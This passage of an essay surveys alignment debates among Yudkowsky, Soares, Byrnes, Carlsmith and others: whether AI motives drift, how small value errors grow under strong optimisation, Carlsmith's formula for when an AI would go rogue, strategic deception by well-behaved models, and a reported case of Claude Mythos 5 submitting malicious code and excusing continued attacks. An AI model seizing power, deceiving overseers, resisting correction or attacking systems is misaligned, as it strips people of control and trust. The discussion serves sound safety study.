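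Soares has a more general argument, which Byrnes reports without fully accepting. To make original discoveries, an AI has to think about its own thinking, and this will lead it to re-examine what it wants. If its helpfulness is a collection of habits, the AI may reorganise them into something else. Testing the AI beforehand would not rule this out. Byrnes says that he has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

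Optimists can reply that an aim often survives a change in the concepts behind it. Doctors kept trying to cure people when they stopped explaining disease by an imbalance of bodily fluids and began explaining it by germs. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that concepts exist to carry over to new situations, so behaviour that depends on concepts should carry over better than behaviour that depends on surface features. This reply is good if training attaches the motive to a concept like "the patient's health", but weaker if the motive depends on something more like the enjoyment of a view.

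A willingness to accept correction may be harder to preserve than other motives. An AI that lets people change its values could lose this willingness in one of the changes, and would then resist any attempt to restore it. If each major revision carried a 1% risk of this, the willingness would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 revisions. Developers can counter this by using AIs that still accept correction to help keep the next ones correctable, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

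Researchers could compare these views by letting an AI work alone for weeks in an unfamiliar field and checking whether it still applies its original motives in the same way. Pessimists expect its conduct to drift as it revises its own concepts, even without retraining. Optimists expect its conduct to stay the same or to change in ways its developers would approve of once they understood the reasons.

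### How exact must the match be?

If an AI's motives do last but are slightly wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be fatal when the AI is very powerful, because strong optimisation finds the cases where a small error matters most. Suppose an AI overrates one plan in a million so badly that it ranks that plan above any it judges accurately. If it compares 100 plans, it has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan. If it compares ten million, it will find about ten and choose one of them, even though its values are just as accurate as before.

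In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) largely accepts this reasoning for one kind of AI. He agrees that the result will be roughly worthless to people if an AI cares about the long-term state of the world, has values that are not exactly right and optimises for them extremely hard. He also thinks it quite plausible that present methods produce strange motives. But he denies that developers need what Yudkowsky calls a *sovereign*, an AI they could trust to run the universe. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions and don't try to seize power at all, and he argues that this goal leaves far more room for error.

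He divides the relevant motives into four. *Ambition* is how much an AI wants the power it could gain by going rogue, and *inhibition* is how averse it is to the actions this would take. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt. *Satisfaction* is how content it is with the best option that people allow. With made-up numbers for each, the AI would go rogue if

p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction,

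where p is its chance of success. Let ambition be 100, failure aversion 50, inhibition 30 and satisfaction 20. If p is 0.5, the left side is 50 − 25 − 30 = −5, and the AI behaves. If p is 0.99, the left side is 68.5, and it goes rogue unless its inhibition is at least 78.5.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume the second case, in which taking over is so easy that any ambition is enough to motivate an AI to do it. In the first case, an AI can have some odd ambitions and still be safe, so its developers can work on limiting its opportunities to take over as well as on shaping its motives. This applies especially to AIs of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith hopes will help make later ones safe.

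Carlsmith would also like inhibition to work as a refusal that no benefit can outweigh, however large. A person who is honest in this sense will not lie now, even to prevent themselves from telling five lies later. They don't search the world for ways to minimise lying, so a slightly unusual idea of honesty need not lead to extreme behaviour. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but are still reliable enough for many practical uses.

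Carlsmith accepts that companies will want AIs that pursue long-term results under instruction, and the best reply to him concerns these AIs. If such an AI refuses to break the law, it has a reason to look for something just as harmful that the law doesn't forbid. Each prohibition rules out some plans, and a better planner finds more of the plans that remain. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. The malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted to a real project gives some support to both sides. The model had found excuses to continue when it had no explicit instruction not to attack, but adding one stopped most of the simulated repeats.

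Part of this disagreement is again about which standard to use. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the intention standard to the world an AI would create if nothing stopped it, while Carlsmith applies it to what the AI does in the situations it will actually face. Even if they agreed on Carlsmith's version, they could still disagree about what happens as AIs search harder. Carlsmith would expect an AI's refusals to hold roughly as well when it has a thousand routes as when it has ten. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect violations to become more common, mostly by routes nobody had thought to forbid.

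Simplicia gives a reason to think the errors themselves might shrink. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people can't see. After training on such pictures, a classifier is harder to fool, and the changes that still fool it tend to affect human perception too, so its remaining mistakes are more like ours. Doomimir is unimpressed because he thinks a good future requires a far more precise match than this kind of progress can produce.

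### What can weaker systems reveal about stronger ones?

Nobody can test a superhuman AI before one exists, so every prediction about one relies on evidence from something weaker. Doomimir compares a well-behaved model to a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back. The repayment doesn't show that anyone should lend him more, because he may have repaid it to be trusted with a larger sum.

The comparison covers only AIs that behave well as a strategy. Simplicia asks Doomimir how his forecast would change if developers had found a way to prevent such deception. He answers that deception is not a special case that can be set aside. People who put out poisoned bait for ants don't usually think of themselves as deceiving the ants. Similarly, an AI that pursues its own goals may mislead people without thinking of its words as statements to them.

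*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives a different reason for caution, based on a mistake Gillen thinks he made. Language models seemed to him to be useful without choosing their actions to bring about distant results. He concluded that people could benefit from them without much danger, since a system without goals has no goals to be misaligned. He still thinks this was roughly true of those models, but he now thinks he was wrong to extend it to AIs with useful superhuman abilities. To deal with new obstacles, such AIs must understand why their actions lead to the intended result. On this view, the good behaviour of earlier models is weak evidence about these AIs because the earlier models lacked the feature that creates the danger.

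Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to a commenter who argued that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, methods that work on one will probably work on the next, and developers can correct what they missed. The commenter also noted that developers give models vastly more detail about human values than Ev gave humans, including court judgments and thousands of philosophy books. Byrnes answered that he fears the change from systems that people improve to systems that keep learning by themselves, which is not a matter of scale. In early 2025 he thought this change had not begun.

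Optimists object that such arguments protect the theory from any possible evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that the two present no theory that data could refute. Carlsmith makes the complaint more carefully. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved in strange and hostile ways, and many people took this as evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith argues that if they do, they should also count the fact that such incidents have not been more common as evidence against that view. They could consistently say that neither is evidence about superhuman AI, but then they should use the bad cases only as illustrations.

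That is a fair demand, and it also applies to optimists who cite good behaviour and explain away failures. But it doesn't require giving good and bad cases equal weight. If a bad motive would usually stay hidden in a weak system, one clear failure is more informative than many ordinary successes.

How much a test reveals also depends on what changes afterwards. If developers give the tested AI new responsibilities, they change only its situation. If they replace it with a more capable model, they change the system too, and if they also adopt a new training method, the old results may hardly apply. Optimists expect these changes to be small enough that the rate of bad behaviour in one generation predicts the rate in the next. Pessimists expect such forecasts to work for a while and then fail badly at about the point where AIs begin to learn and plan without people.
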